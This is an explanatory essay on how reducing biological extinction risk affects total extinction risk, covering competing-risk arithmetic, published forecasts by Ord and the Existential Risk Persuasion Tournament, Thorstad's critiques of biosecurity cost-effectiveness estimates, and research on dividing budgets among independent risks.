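# Does reducing biological risk lower the total risk of human extinction?

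## What the question asks

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and containing dangerous disease outbreaks, whether they start naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. A small part of the field deals with pandemics severe enough to cause human extinction. People who do or fund that work often defend it as a way to make extinction less likely. But researchers also worry about other possible causes of extinction, including nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and natural events such as asteroid impacts. Humanity would still face those risks even if it prevented such pandemics.

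In a simplified example, an engineered pandemic has a 2% chance of killing everyone over the next century, and all other dangers together, excluding natural pandemics, have a 10% chance. A programme of laboratory controls, early detection and protective equipment then halves the 2%. How this changes the chance of extinction from any cause depends on which risk one measures and over how long, so it helps to define some terms.

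| Term | Meaning | In the stylised case |
|---|---|---|
| Biological extinction risk (b) | The chance that a biological catastrophe causes extinction within the period, if nothing else does so first | 2%, falling to 1% |
| Background risk (n) | The extinction risk from all other causes | 10% |
| Total extinction risk | The chance of extinction from any cause within the period | 11.8%, falling to 10.9% |
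| Period risk | The risk in one period, such as a century | 11.8% for this century |
| Cumulative risk | The chance of at least one catastrophe, here extinction, over many periods | 71.5% over ten centuries, if each carries 11.8% |
| Absolute reduction | The percentage points by which a risk falls | 1 point off b, 0.9 points off the total |
| Relative reduction | The fraction of a risk that goes away | 50% of b, 7.6% of the total |

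The total starts slightly below 12% because humanity can go extinct only once. The programme's backers could truthfully advertise a 50% cut in biological risk, but the total risk of extinction falls by less than 8%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that ignoring background risk and using cumulative risk instead of period risk are among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of this kind of work.

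### Three readings

If nothing else changes and only this century counts, total extinction risk falls by 0.9 percentage points. It falls by less than a full point because, in some of the futures where the programme prevents a lethal pandemic, something else kills everyone before the century ends.

Humanity could survive a biological threat and still go extinct later from another cause. If the risk of extinction is 11.8% in this and every later century, humanity has a 71.5% chance of going extinct within the next thousand years, and a programme whose effect lasts for one century lowers that only to 71.2%. The people it saves gain the time before any later extinction, which may be long. But anyone who cares mainly about whether humanity lasts will want to know whether the programme only delays extinction. That depends largely on the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that extinction risk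 is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level.

Both calculations hold background risk at 10%, but the programme could change it. Emergency planning for pandemics could help the survivors of a nuclear war. A group that can't get biological weapons could turn to other weapons. If the programme lowers background risk to 9%, the total falls to 9.9%, and the benefit is about twice the original. If the programme raises background risk to 11%, the total is 11.9%, slightly worse than with no programme. A spillover is a change in another risk caused by work on biological risk or by a biological catastrophe. Displacement is the harmful kind, in which lowering one risk raises another.

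### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Published figures often describe different outcomes under similar names. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) use a scale that runs from small incidents to global catastrophes, which they put loosely at 100 million deaths, and then to existential risk, meaning human extinction. Other writers use "existential" more broadly, for extinction or any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. From here on, "existential" has this broader meaning.

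Gregory Lewis, in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, guesses that a biological event begins to threaten civilisation when it kills around 10% of humanity, which is at the upper limit of the historical record. By the figures he uses, the Black Death killed roughly a tenth of the people then alive and the 1918 influenza killed between 2.5% and 5%, and humanity recovered from both. He places antibiotic resistance below this threshold, even in a worst case of 100 million deaths over 35 years, because people lived without antibiotics for most of history.

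A rise in the risk of epidemics is weak evidence about extinction. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Assuming AI systems met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test, the median estimate was five times higher, at 1.5%. But 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000, and the estimates don't show how many of the extra epidemics would be anywhere near large enough to threaten the species.

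### Published estimates

There are no past human extinctions from which to compute a rate, so every figure in this area is a judgement that someone made on a particular date.

The philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) cover existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, over the hundred years to 2120. Later writers sometimes present them as chances of extinction by 2100, which overstates what Ord claimed about extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* does this with his estimate of total risk.

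Two years later, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the all-cause figures, and a companion piece by Bridget Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the biological ones. The organisers kept biological extinction out of the main debate because they feared that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas. They asked about it in surveys before and after, without requesting reasons, and only seven biorisk experts answered the later survey.

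Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, which they consider unreliable, and add some rough models of their own. One multiplies the yearly chance of a pandemic starting in research on dangerous pathogens by a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic ends in existential catastrophe, a number they call somewhat arbitrary. Their other models extrapolate from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than five billion people, and assume that a tenth of those events lead to extinction. The models therefore rest on a guess about how likely mass death is to lead to extinction, which is what matters most here.

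The newest figure comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who by 2025 was running the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. When the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours asked him about risks within our lifetimes, he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1% to 3%.

| Who and when | Outcome and period | Biological | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
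| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% engineered, 0.05% natural | – |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Extinction, per century | 0.00016% to 0.014%, depending on the model | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 1 in 30 engineered, 1 in 10,000 natural | 1 in 6 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction (under 5,000 people left) by 2100 | 0.01% engineered, 0.0018% natural | 1% |
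| Experts, 2022 | The same | 1% engineered, 0.01% natural (biorisk experts) | 6% (all domain experts) |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Catastrophe that threatens human survival, within our lifetimes | 1% to 3% | – |

The effect of reducing biological risk on the total depends on biology's share of the total as well as its level. Halving the engineered-pandemic figure in each row would lower Ord's total from about 17% to about 15%, the experts' from 6% to about 5.5%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to 0.995%. Even eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics would leave 99% of the superforecasters' total. These calculations treat medians as if they were one person's beliefs, which is rough, especially in the experts' row, where the two figures come from different groups. Every group in the tournament thought biology less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear war.

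The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher figures for AI also gave higher figures for biology and nuclear weapons. A reader who combines one participant's high value of b with another's low value of n ends up with a view that few of the forecasters held.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, though accuracy over a few years may be a poor guide to accuracy for 2100. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup of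 effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Wording can also affect the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants.

### The dispute over biological extinction

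In the tournament, most of the gap between superforecasters' and biorisk experts' extinction estimates comes from what they expect to happen after a catastrophe has begun. Superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8% and biorisk experts put it at 3%, a difference of a factor of about four, but their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of 100. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that superforecasters expect roughly one such catastrophe in 80 to cause extinction, and the experts one in three.

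There are good reasons to think the last step is very hard. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who favour more work on the problem, note that a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and outrun detection and treatment. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues the point much more strongly against Ord. He notes that past plagues killed a quarter to a half of the people in some regions without ending civilisation there, and that only one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island, is confirmed to have gone extinct from disease. Ord accepts most of this, and himself uses humanity's long survival to argue that natural pandemics carry little extinction risk. Thorstad objects that Ord offers nothing to support the specific figure of 1 in 10,000, when the true figure could be many orders of magnitude smaller.

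Thorstad relies largely on the views of specialists about engineered pandemics. A thousand-page risk assessment for the US government covered research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and modelled no accident with more than 80 million deaths. A weapons expert who studied the Soviet biological programme concluded that in 20 years it produced nothing that would have changed the outcome of a battle. States that want a deterrent already have nuclear weapons, which they can direct at chosen targets. Researchers who study bioterrorism expect crude attacks with far fewer casualties than the popular scenarios suggest. Thorstad thinks that Ord's evidence consists of facts the sceptics also accept, and that no argument leads from those facts to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

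One disagreement is over whether the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it did, and Ord cites the cult as his best example of people with that motive. Thorstad says the research record shows this is false. If he is right, fewer known groups have had both the motive and some scientific skill, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie name others that had the motive.

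Those who rate the risk higher reply that the record doesn't describe the relevant danger. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce, but a designer could aim for something else. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their own low estimates leave out the main future danger, technology that puts advanced weapons within reach of many more people. A commenter on Thorstad's essay argues that nobody today could have empirical evidence about what amateurs will be able to do in a laboratory in 2085. Snyder-Beattie grants that there is a strong argument against contagious weapons, since they would also harm whoever released them. But the Soviet Union invested heavily in contagious agents anyway, and he thinks that weapons programmes develop bureaucratic interests that diverge from strategy.

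These replies weaken Thorstad's argument from the past by showing why the natural record cannot set an upper limit on engineered risk, but they don't show that the risk is 3% or 1%. The biorisk experts' 1% is also in slight tension with their median forecast for biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, which was zero. Both answers can be right if the danger comes late in the century or by some other route. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a release by an AI system, and that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular pathways.

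Millett and Snyder-Beattie also argue that uncertainty should make people more worried when the best estimate is very low. If someone's model puts the risk at one in a million, but they allow a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real risk is 1%, their overall estimate should be about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility of error. This is a fair reason to distrust the extremely small probabilities that Thorstad mentions, but it doesn't narrow the estimate much. If the chance of error is 0.1% instead of 10%, the overall estimate falls to about 1 in 90,000, and nobody can determine from evidence about past pandemics which of those two chances to use.

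## How biological risk combines with other risks in one period

Humanity survives a century only if it survives every danger in that century. Suppose the dangers are independent, so that knowing whether a lethal pandemic would strike tells nobody anything about whether something else would. The chance of surviving them all is then the chance of surviving biology, 1 − b, times the chance of surviving everything else, 1 − n. Total extinction risk, R, is the remainder:

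R = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − n) = b + n − bn

The last term removes a double count. In 1,000 centuries like the one in the simplified example, where b is 2% and n is 10%, a pandemic capable of killing everyone would strike in 20 and some other fatal catastrophe in 100. Both would happen in two of those centuries, so humanity would go extinct in 118 of them, not 120.

Now a programme lowers b by an amount d. The chance of surviving biology rises by d and the chance of surviving everything else stays where it was, so total risk falls by

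d(1 − n)

Halving b prevents a pandemic in ten of the 1,000 centuries. In one of those ten, another catastrophe causes extinction anyway, so the programme prevents extinction in the other nine.

Independence is a strong assumption. If some centuries were more dangerous in every way, the two groups would overlap more and the programme would save fewer than nine. Risks can also affect one another, which could raise or lower that number. The independent case is a baseline without either effect.

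### Points and proportions

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 (3.3%) from engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 (16.7%) in total. The same arithmetic works for these estimates if all such catastrophes are about equally bad, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Total existential risk* describes as a usually reasonable assumption.

The background risk, n, follows from the total risk and the biological risk, b. The chance of surviving everything is 83.3% and the chance of surviving engineered pandemics is 96.7%, so the chance of surviving the other risks is 83.3 / 96.7, or 86.2%, and n is about 13.8%. Halving b lowers biological risk by 1.67 percentage points and total risk by 1.67 × 0.862, or 1.44 points, from 16.67% to 15.23%.

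The 0.23-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and shouldn't be treated as precise. But the discount grows with n. If other dangers have a 90% chance of ending humanity this century, halving the same 3.3% biological risk lowers the total by only 0.17 points.

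| Background risk (n) | Total risk before | Total risk after halving b | Fall in points | Relative reduction in the total | Proportional gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.30% | 2.65% | 1.65 | 38% | 1.72% |
| 13.8% | 16.67% | 15.23% | 1.44 | 8.6% | 1.72% |
| 50% | 51.67% | 50.83% | 0.83 | 1.6% | 1.72% |
| 90% | 90.33% | 90.17% | 0.17 | 0.2% | 1.72% |

The relative gain in survival, shown in the last column, is the same for every value of n. The chance of survival is (1 − b)(1 − n) before the programme and (1 − b + d)(1 − n) afterwards. The background term (1 − n) cancels when we divide the second by the first, so the relative gain is d/(1 − b). For a pessimist who puts n at 90%, survival rises from 9.67% to 9.83%, and for an optimist who puts it at 1%, survival rises from 95.70% to 97.35%, which is a relative gain of 1.72% in both cases.

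Both statements are true because they use different denominators. The fall in percentage points is the share of all possible futures in which a biosecurity programme prevents extinction, and this share is small when n is high. The proportional gain divides the number of those same futures by the number in which humanity would have survived anyway. A high n reduces both numbers by the same factor, so the proportional gain does not depend on n.

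Whether to measure the gain in percentage points or as a proportion depends on the comparison. Points matter in a choice between biosecurity and, say, a vaccine that will save children next year. If survival has a fixed value, the programme is worth d(1 − n) times that value, so someone who puts n at 90% should value it at less than an eighth of what someone with Ord's figures (n = 13.8%) would. Whether survival does have a fixed value, given the risks of later centuries, is a separate question. In a choice between two ways of preventing extinction, points and proportions give the same ranking, because both options start from the same chance of survival. The pessimist still has a reason to prefer work on the other dangers, provided that a point off them costs no more. Taking one point off n raises the chance of survival by a proportion of 10% when n is 90%, and by about 1.2% when n is 13.8%.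 The proportional gain from biosecurity is the same in both cases, so the pessimist prefers the alternative only because its return is larger.

### Why progress on one risk raises the value of work on another

Economists call two activities complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. Efforts to reduce independent extinction risks are complements because the reduction in total risk, d(1 − n), grows as n shrinks. If other work cut the pessimist's n from 90% to 45%, halving biological risk would lower the total by 0.92 points instead of 0.17. Reducing biological risk also makes preventing nuclear war more valuable.

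When one programme lowers b by d and another lowers n by e, the total falls by

d(1 − n) + e(1 − b) + de

The last term can't be credited to either programme alone, because it covers the futures in which both dangers would have struck and humanity needs both programmes to survive. In an extreme case where b and n are each 50%, total risk is 75%. Eliminating only one danger lowers it by 25 percentage points, while eliminating both removes all 75.

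The reductions in risk from separate interventions therefore don't sum to the reduction from doing them all. With Ord's figures, eliminating engineered pandemics alone would lower the total by 2.87 percentage points, and eliminating everything else alone would lower it by 13.33. These sum to 16.2, but doing both would remove the full 16.67. A biosecurity funder who eliminates engineered pandemics after all the other dangers have gone can claim 3.33 points instead of 2.87 for the same work.

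Ord discusses such effects in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. He notes there, as the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga points out, that they make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. Ord's estimates are already near that range, and the part of the reduction that can't be assigned to either programme alone is less than half a percentage point. Complementarity also doesn't account for cost. People tend to take the cheap steps in a field first, so reducing biological risk by another percentage point may be worth a little more than the previous reduction but cost many times as much.

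### Competing causes of death

A person can die only once, so causes of death combine in the same way, and demographers studied this long before anyone applied it to extinction. The theory goes back to the eighteenth century, when Daniel Bernoulli studied how mortality would change if smallpox disappeared.

Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, described a paradox he named after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. Cancer then caused about 18% of deaths in the United States, so a cure would seem to reduce deaths by 18%. But everyone dies of something, so in the long run a cure would seem only to shift deaths to other causes, such as heart disease. Keyfitz calculated that eliminating cancer would have added 2.265 years, or about 3%, to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates.

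The benefit of curing a disease depends on how much longer the people it saves will live. Ending tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth lengthened life considerably because the survivors were mostly young and had decades before the next likely cause of death. Curing cancer would add less, since cancer patients are older and heart disease kills, on average, only about ten years later than cancer does.

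Keyfitz also worked out the short run, where his result matches the one-period formula. If doctors averted the 30,000 cancer deaths expected in the coming month, about 24 of those people would die of something else before the month ended, assuming they were otherwise in average health for their age. The background risk over a month is 0.08%, so nearly all of them would still be alive at the end of it. Over a lifetime the background risk is 100%, so averting cancer deaths doesn't reduce the total number of deaths, and demographers measure years of life instead. For extinction, the background risk over a century lies between these extremes, and 1 − n is the share of the benefit that remains at the end of the period.

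The parallel also shows an ambiguity in published estimates. An estimate can give the chance that a danger would cause extinction if it were the only one, or the chance that it actually causes extinction when another danger may do so first. The figure b is the first kind. If Ord's 3.3% is too, and if each danger is spread evenly over the century, an engineered pandemic would be the actual cause in about 3.1% of futures. Forecasters seldom say which kind they mean, though the difference hardly matters at these levels.

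Complementarity shows up in mortality data. Keyfitz calculated how much a 1% cut in each cause's death rates would add to life expectancy. For cancer among American men, the gain rose from 0.019% in 1930 to 0.030% in 1964, while deaths from tuberculosis and other infections, which used to kill people before cancer could, became much rarer. Some of that rise may reflect more cancer, but a later comparison is harder to explain that way. Canudas-Romo and his co-authors found that Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though cancer mortality had fallen, which helped people live longer. Fewer deaths from other causes would produce that pattern, because someone who escapes cancer then has longer to live.

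Keyfitz warned that his figures are upper limits. People who get cancer are probably more prone to other diseases than average, so a cure would extend their lives by less than a calculation that treats causes of death as independent would suggest. He added that if cancer and heart disease are both expressions of ageing, removing either may achieve little and ageing is the better target.

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same structure. A person who is likely to die soon of one disease gains little by avoiding another. A programme that removes the first disease therefore gives people a reason to protect themselves against the rest, so it reduces mortality by more than the deaths it prevents directly. An evaluation that looks only at the targeted disease will miss this. An earlier version,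 *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), tested the idea on the United Nations' Expanded Programme on Immunization. It reported spillovers to causes of death that had no medical link with the vaccine and that people could affect only by changing their behaviour.

The formula shows only that work on other risks becomes more valuable after b falls. Dow and colleagues also claim that people notice this and do more of that work. Parents can see that a vaccinated child is more likely to live, but a government would have to notice that preventing extinction from another cause had become slightly more valuable. Nothing in the vaccination data suggests that governments make that calculation.

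In their basic argument, Dow and colleagues assume that each cause of death has a fixed date, so a person dies on the earliest one. Delaying any other date is then useless, and the sensible course is to make all the dates the same. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, objects that this reasoning fails when the dates are uncertain. If each cause has a constant yearly chance of killing, life expectancy is one divided by the sum of those chances. Two causes that each kill 1% of people a year give a life expectancy of 50 years. Halving one of them raises it to 67 years, even though the other hasn't changed, and halving both raises it to 100.

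So progress on a single risk is worth something by itself, and the second improvement here adds twice as much as the first. But Chang shows that people will not always respond by buying more of every kind of prevention. Because prevention costs money, someone who spends more on one kind may cut back on another, unless the different kinds strongly reinforce one another. Extinction risk is much more like Chang's case than the fixed-date case, since nobody knows when any of the disasters would happen.

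### Dividing a budget

Complementarity changes the best way to divide money between risks. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best division and tests whether people find it.

In their model, a planner divides a fixed budget among several independent risks. Humanity survives risk i with probability sᵢ if nobody spends anything on it. Each dollar spent on the risk raises that probability by a fixed amount aᵢ, which they call the risk's addressability, so spending vᵢ raises it to sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. The planner maximizes the product of these probabilities. Most familiar decisions involve maximizing a sum instead, because if one thing goes wrong, it still matters a great deal whether the others do.

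The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so a dollar spent on risk i multiplies it by 1 + aᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the chance of surviving that risk and aᵢ is its addressability. The first dollar therefore does the most good on the risk with the lowest s/a, a ratio that Elga and colleagues call "complacency". Spending on a risk raises its complacency. When it reaches that of the next risk, the planner starts to split the money equally between the two. If the budget is large enough, the planner later adds a third risk to the split.

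Suppose a planner has $100 million to spend on three risks. Humanity's chances of surviving them are 20%, 50% and 60%, and spending the whole budget on one risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 40, 40 or 20 percentage points respectively. Dividing each survival chance by the gain per dollar gives ratios of $50 million, $125 million and $300 million. The planner should spend $75 million on the first risk, which raises its ratio to that of the second, then split the remaining $25 million evenly between those two and spend nothing on the third. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 6% to about 18%, whereas an even three-way split would raise it only to 14%.

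Under the rule, the better option can be one that looks much weaker on its own. In an example from the paper, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives a 3.2% chance (4% × 80%). The five-point increase is better because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, more than the doubling from the 40-point increase.

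In their experiments, Elga and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, and asked them to imagine running an organisation that works on existential risk. Each problem gave the chances of three independent disasters and how much $100 million would lower each chance. Participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among the three to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. Each person solved six of the 120 different problems.

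In the first experiment, 783 people finished and passed an attention check. On average, they spread the money more evenly than they should have. Entropy, which is higher for a more even division, averaged 1.03 for the participants and 0.83 for the best answers. Participants favoured risks that responded well to money (those with high addressability), but they did too little for the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. When the researchers fitted the same simple formula to the participants' choices and to the best answers, the participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it deserved and the survival chance only about 27%. They had not simply misread the task as adding up survival chances, because someone who did that would put all the money into the most addressable risk.

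A second experiment was designed to make the answer easier to see. One group of 797 people saw the same problems stated as the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which nearly gave them the ratio. People still divided the budget in much the same way. The factor may have confused them, since 59% of the recruits who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

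In total, 2,072 people successfully took part in the two experiments, so the tendency to spread money evenly is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. It is less clear how far people who decide real budgets share this tendency. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes with abstract numbers, and Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the work with policymakers. They also suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, so that nobody has to compare projects one at a time, but they did not test whether this helps.

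### How much the correction matters

The experimental problems also assume much higher risks than most forecasters think we face. In a comment on Elga's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the disasters in the illustrated example have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving without any intervention. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%, and in that case the total risk is nearly the sum of the separate risks. A planner can then add up the reductions in each risk and fund whichever project removes the most percentage points per dollar. He argued that this works even when the risks are as high as 10%.

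Elga answered with a calculation for two risks. Raising the chance of surviving one risk by a small amount x raises the chance of surviving both by x times the chance of surviving the other. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point does 10% more good than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. With chances of 80% and 99%, it does about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when every survival chance is above 90%.

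For biological risk, the size of the correction depends mostly on n. On Ord's figures, cutting the background risk by one percentage point lowers total risk 12% more than cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by one point. A funder who chose the project with the larger fall in its own risk would lose at most about 11% of the possible benefit, and only when the two falls were almost equal. On the superforecasters' figures, with a total risk of 1%, the correction is around 1%. Estimates of how many points a programme would remove are far less accurate than that, so Grilo's simple addition is good enough for most of the published estimates. It is badly wrong for the pessimist with n at 90%, where a one-point cut in background risk lowers total risk nearly ten times as much as a one-point cut in biological risk.

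Under Grilo's rule, all the money would go to a single risk, as it would under Elga's whenever the budget is too small to change any survival chance by much. Both results depend on each dollar doing as much as the one before. Elga and colleagues call that unrealistic, and Grilo also sets diminishing returns aside. For the world as a whole, Ord instead recommends giving each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk when risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. This division is best for small risks if each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of its original size. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics would then get between a sixth and a fifth of the total, depending on whether one measures their contribution by how much eliminating them would reduce total risk or by their own probability.

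## What survival is worth when later risks remain

Halving biological risk in the simplified example lowers this century's total extinction risk by 0.9 percentage points. The value of that reduction depends on how long humanity lasts in the futures where the programme saves it, which depends on the risks in later centuries.

### If the danger never ends

If the extinction risk is r in every century, humanity's chance of surviving k centuries is (1 − r)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The same happens if the risk varies but always stays above some fixed level greater than zero. In either case, extinction is certain in the long run, and biosecurity can only delay it.

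The value of the programme then lies in the extra time. When it prevents extinction this century, humanity completes the century and faces the usual risk in each later one. The average number of centuries it completes is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

which is about 8.5 when r is 11.8%. A programme that prevents extinction in 0.9% of possible futures therefore adds 0.9% of 8.5 centuries, or about 7.6 years, to the length of time humanity can expect to last.

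The programme also removes 7.6% of this century's total risk, and 7.6 years is 7.6% of a century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, explains why these percentages match. He uses a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same risk and the same value, and shows that removing a fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of one century, however high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk saves humanity in 10% of futures, and it then lasts five centuries on average, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk also adds half a century, because it saves humanity in only 1% of futures but humanity then lasts 50 centuries on average. Eliminating all of this century's risk would add only one century.

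Extinction is not certain if the risk falls towards zero fast enough. Suppose this century's risk is 10% and it halves every century after that. The risk never reaches zero, but the risks from every century add up to only 20%, and humanity has an 81% chance of never going extinct. In that case, a programme that gets humanity through this century lowers the long-run probability of extinction.

### The $250 billion programme

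Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of biosecurity by assuming that humanity, once saved, would last about a million years. The programme they considered would bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie allowed for maintenance and upgrades and estimated that a century of protection would cost $250 billion. They assumed that the programme would remove only 1% of the extinction risk from biology, because anyone who designed a pathogen to kill everyone would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

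They measure the benefit in life-years, where one life-year is one person living for one year. The cost of each is

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N is the number of extinction-level biological events to expect in a century, L is the number of life-years that each would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction. For risks this small, N is practically the same as b. To estimate L, they supposed that 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That gives 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, which they rounded to 10^16.

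If b is 2%, a 1% cut lowers it by 0.02 percentage points, so the programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction. Multiplying that chance by 10^16 life-years gives an expected two trillion life-years saved, at 12.5 cents each. This is their lowest cost estimate, and it uses the Oxford conference survey's figure for engineered pandemics. The cost per life-year is $5 with the survey's figure for natural pandemics, $31 to $1,600 with their model of accidents and misuse in pathogen research, and $18 to $50 with their extrapolation from past wars and terrorist attacks. By the same method, preventing biological disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. They concluded that work on extinction risk was at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity.

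### Adding the later risks

Thorstad keeps the price, the population and the 1% cut, and adds the other dangers. To simplify, he assumes that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never fall in the same century, so the total risk per century is r = b + n without the small correction for double counting. A century with 10 billion people contains 10^12 life-years. At the risk levels he considers, humanity almost never reaches the end of the million years, so the expected future is very close to the sum of an endless series:

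10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = 10^12 × (1/r − 1)

If the programme takes 1% off biological risk in every century, r falls to r − 0.01b for good. The gain is the difference between the new sum and the old one:

10^12 × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10^12 × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

If the programme works in this century alone, it raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.01b, and each future it saves lasts 1/r centuries on average. The gain is then

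10^12 × 0.01b / r

With b at 2% and r at 20%, the permanent cut adds about five billion life-years at $50 each. A cut limited to this century adds one billion at $250 each, 2,000 times the original 12.5 cents.

The figure of $250 per life-year is the fairer comparison. Thorstad describes the original estimate as the value of cutting risk in every century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted only one century's threats, and their $250 billion covers only one century of protection. If protection cost $250 billion in every century humanity reached, the expected cost of a permanent cut would be about five times as large, and the cost per life-year would again be $250.

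The whole gap between 12.5 cents and $250 therefore comes from how long a rescued humanity lasts, which is 10,000 centuries in the original and five in the correction. The one-century calculation gives the original figure when there is almost no later risk. If b is 2% this century and every later century has a total risk of 1 in 100,000, humanity completes about 9,500 of the 10,000 centuries and a life-year costs 13 cents. The cost rises to $1.25 if the risk in each later century is 1 in 1,000, and to $12.50 if it is 1%.

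| Source of b | Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | If total risk stays at 20% | If total risk stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $63,000 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| Wars and terrorism | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

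The last two columns apply Thorstad's one-century formula, but the survey row differs from the one in his 2023 working paper, which has two errors. He copied the survey's lower figure as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, which made the highest costs in that row ten times too low. He also listed $13 for a total risk of 1%, which is the result if biological risk is 2%. Biological risk can't exceed total risk, so a note to his table caps it at 1%, and the formula then gives $25. Both errors make biosecurity look cheaper, so correcting them helps his case. He later published the argument in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024).

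For comparison, Thorstad uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that the best global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars, or roughly $100 per life-year. In the corrected columns, only the top of the survey range, with total risk at 1%, gives a lower cost per life-year. Many of the other costs would still be acceptable to a government that pays tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year. But the claim that work to prevent extinction is at least 100 times better than standard biosecurity no longer holds across the models. If total risk stays at 20%, the costs from the pathogen-research model overlap with the cost of preventing ordinary biological disasters.

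Under constant risk, the one-century programme gains 1% of b/r centuries, so the gain depends only on b/r, biology's share of the total risk. Ord estimates the biological risk at 1 in 30 and the total at 1 in 6. If we treat these as extinction risks that repeat every century, biology's share is 20% and a life-year costs $125. The superforecasters put the total risk much lower, at 1%, but biology's share of it is only a hundredth, so a life-year costs $2,500.

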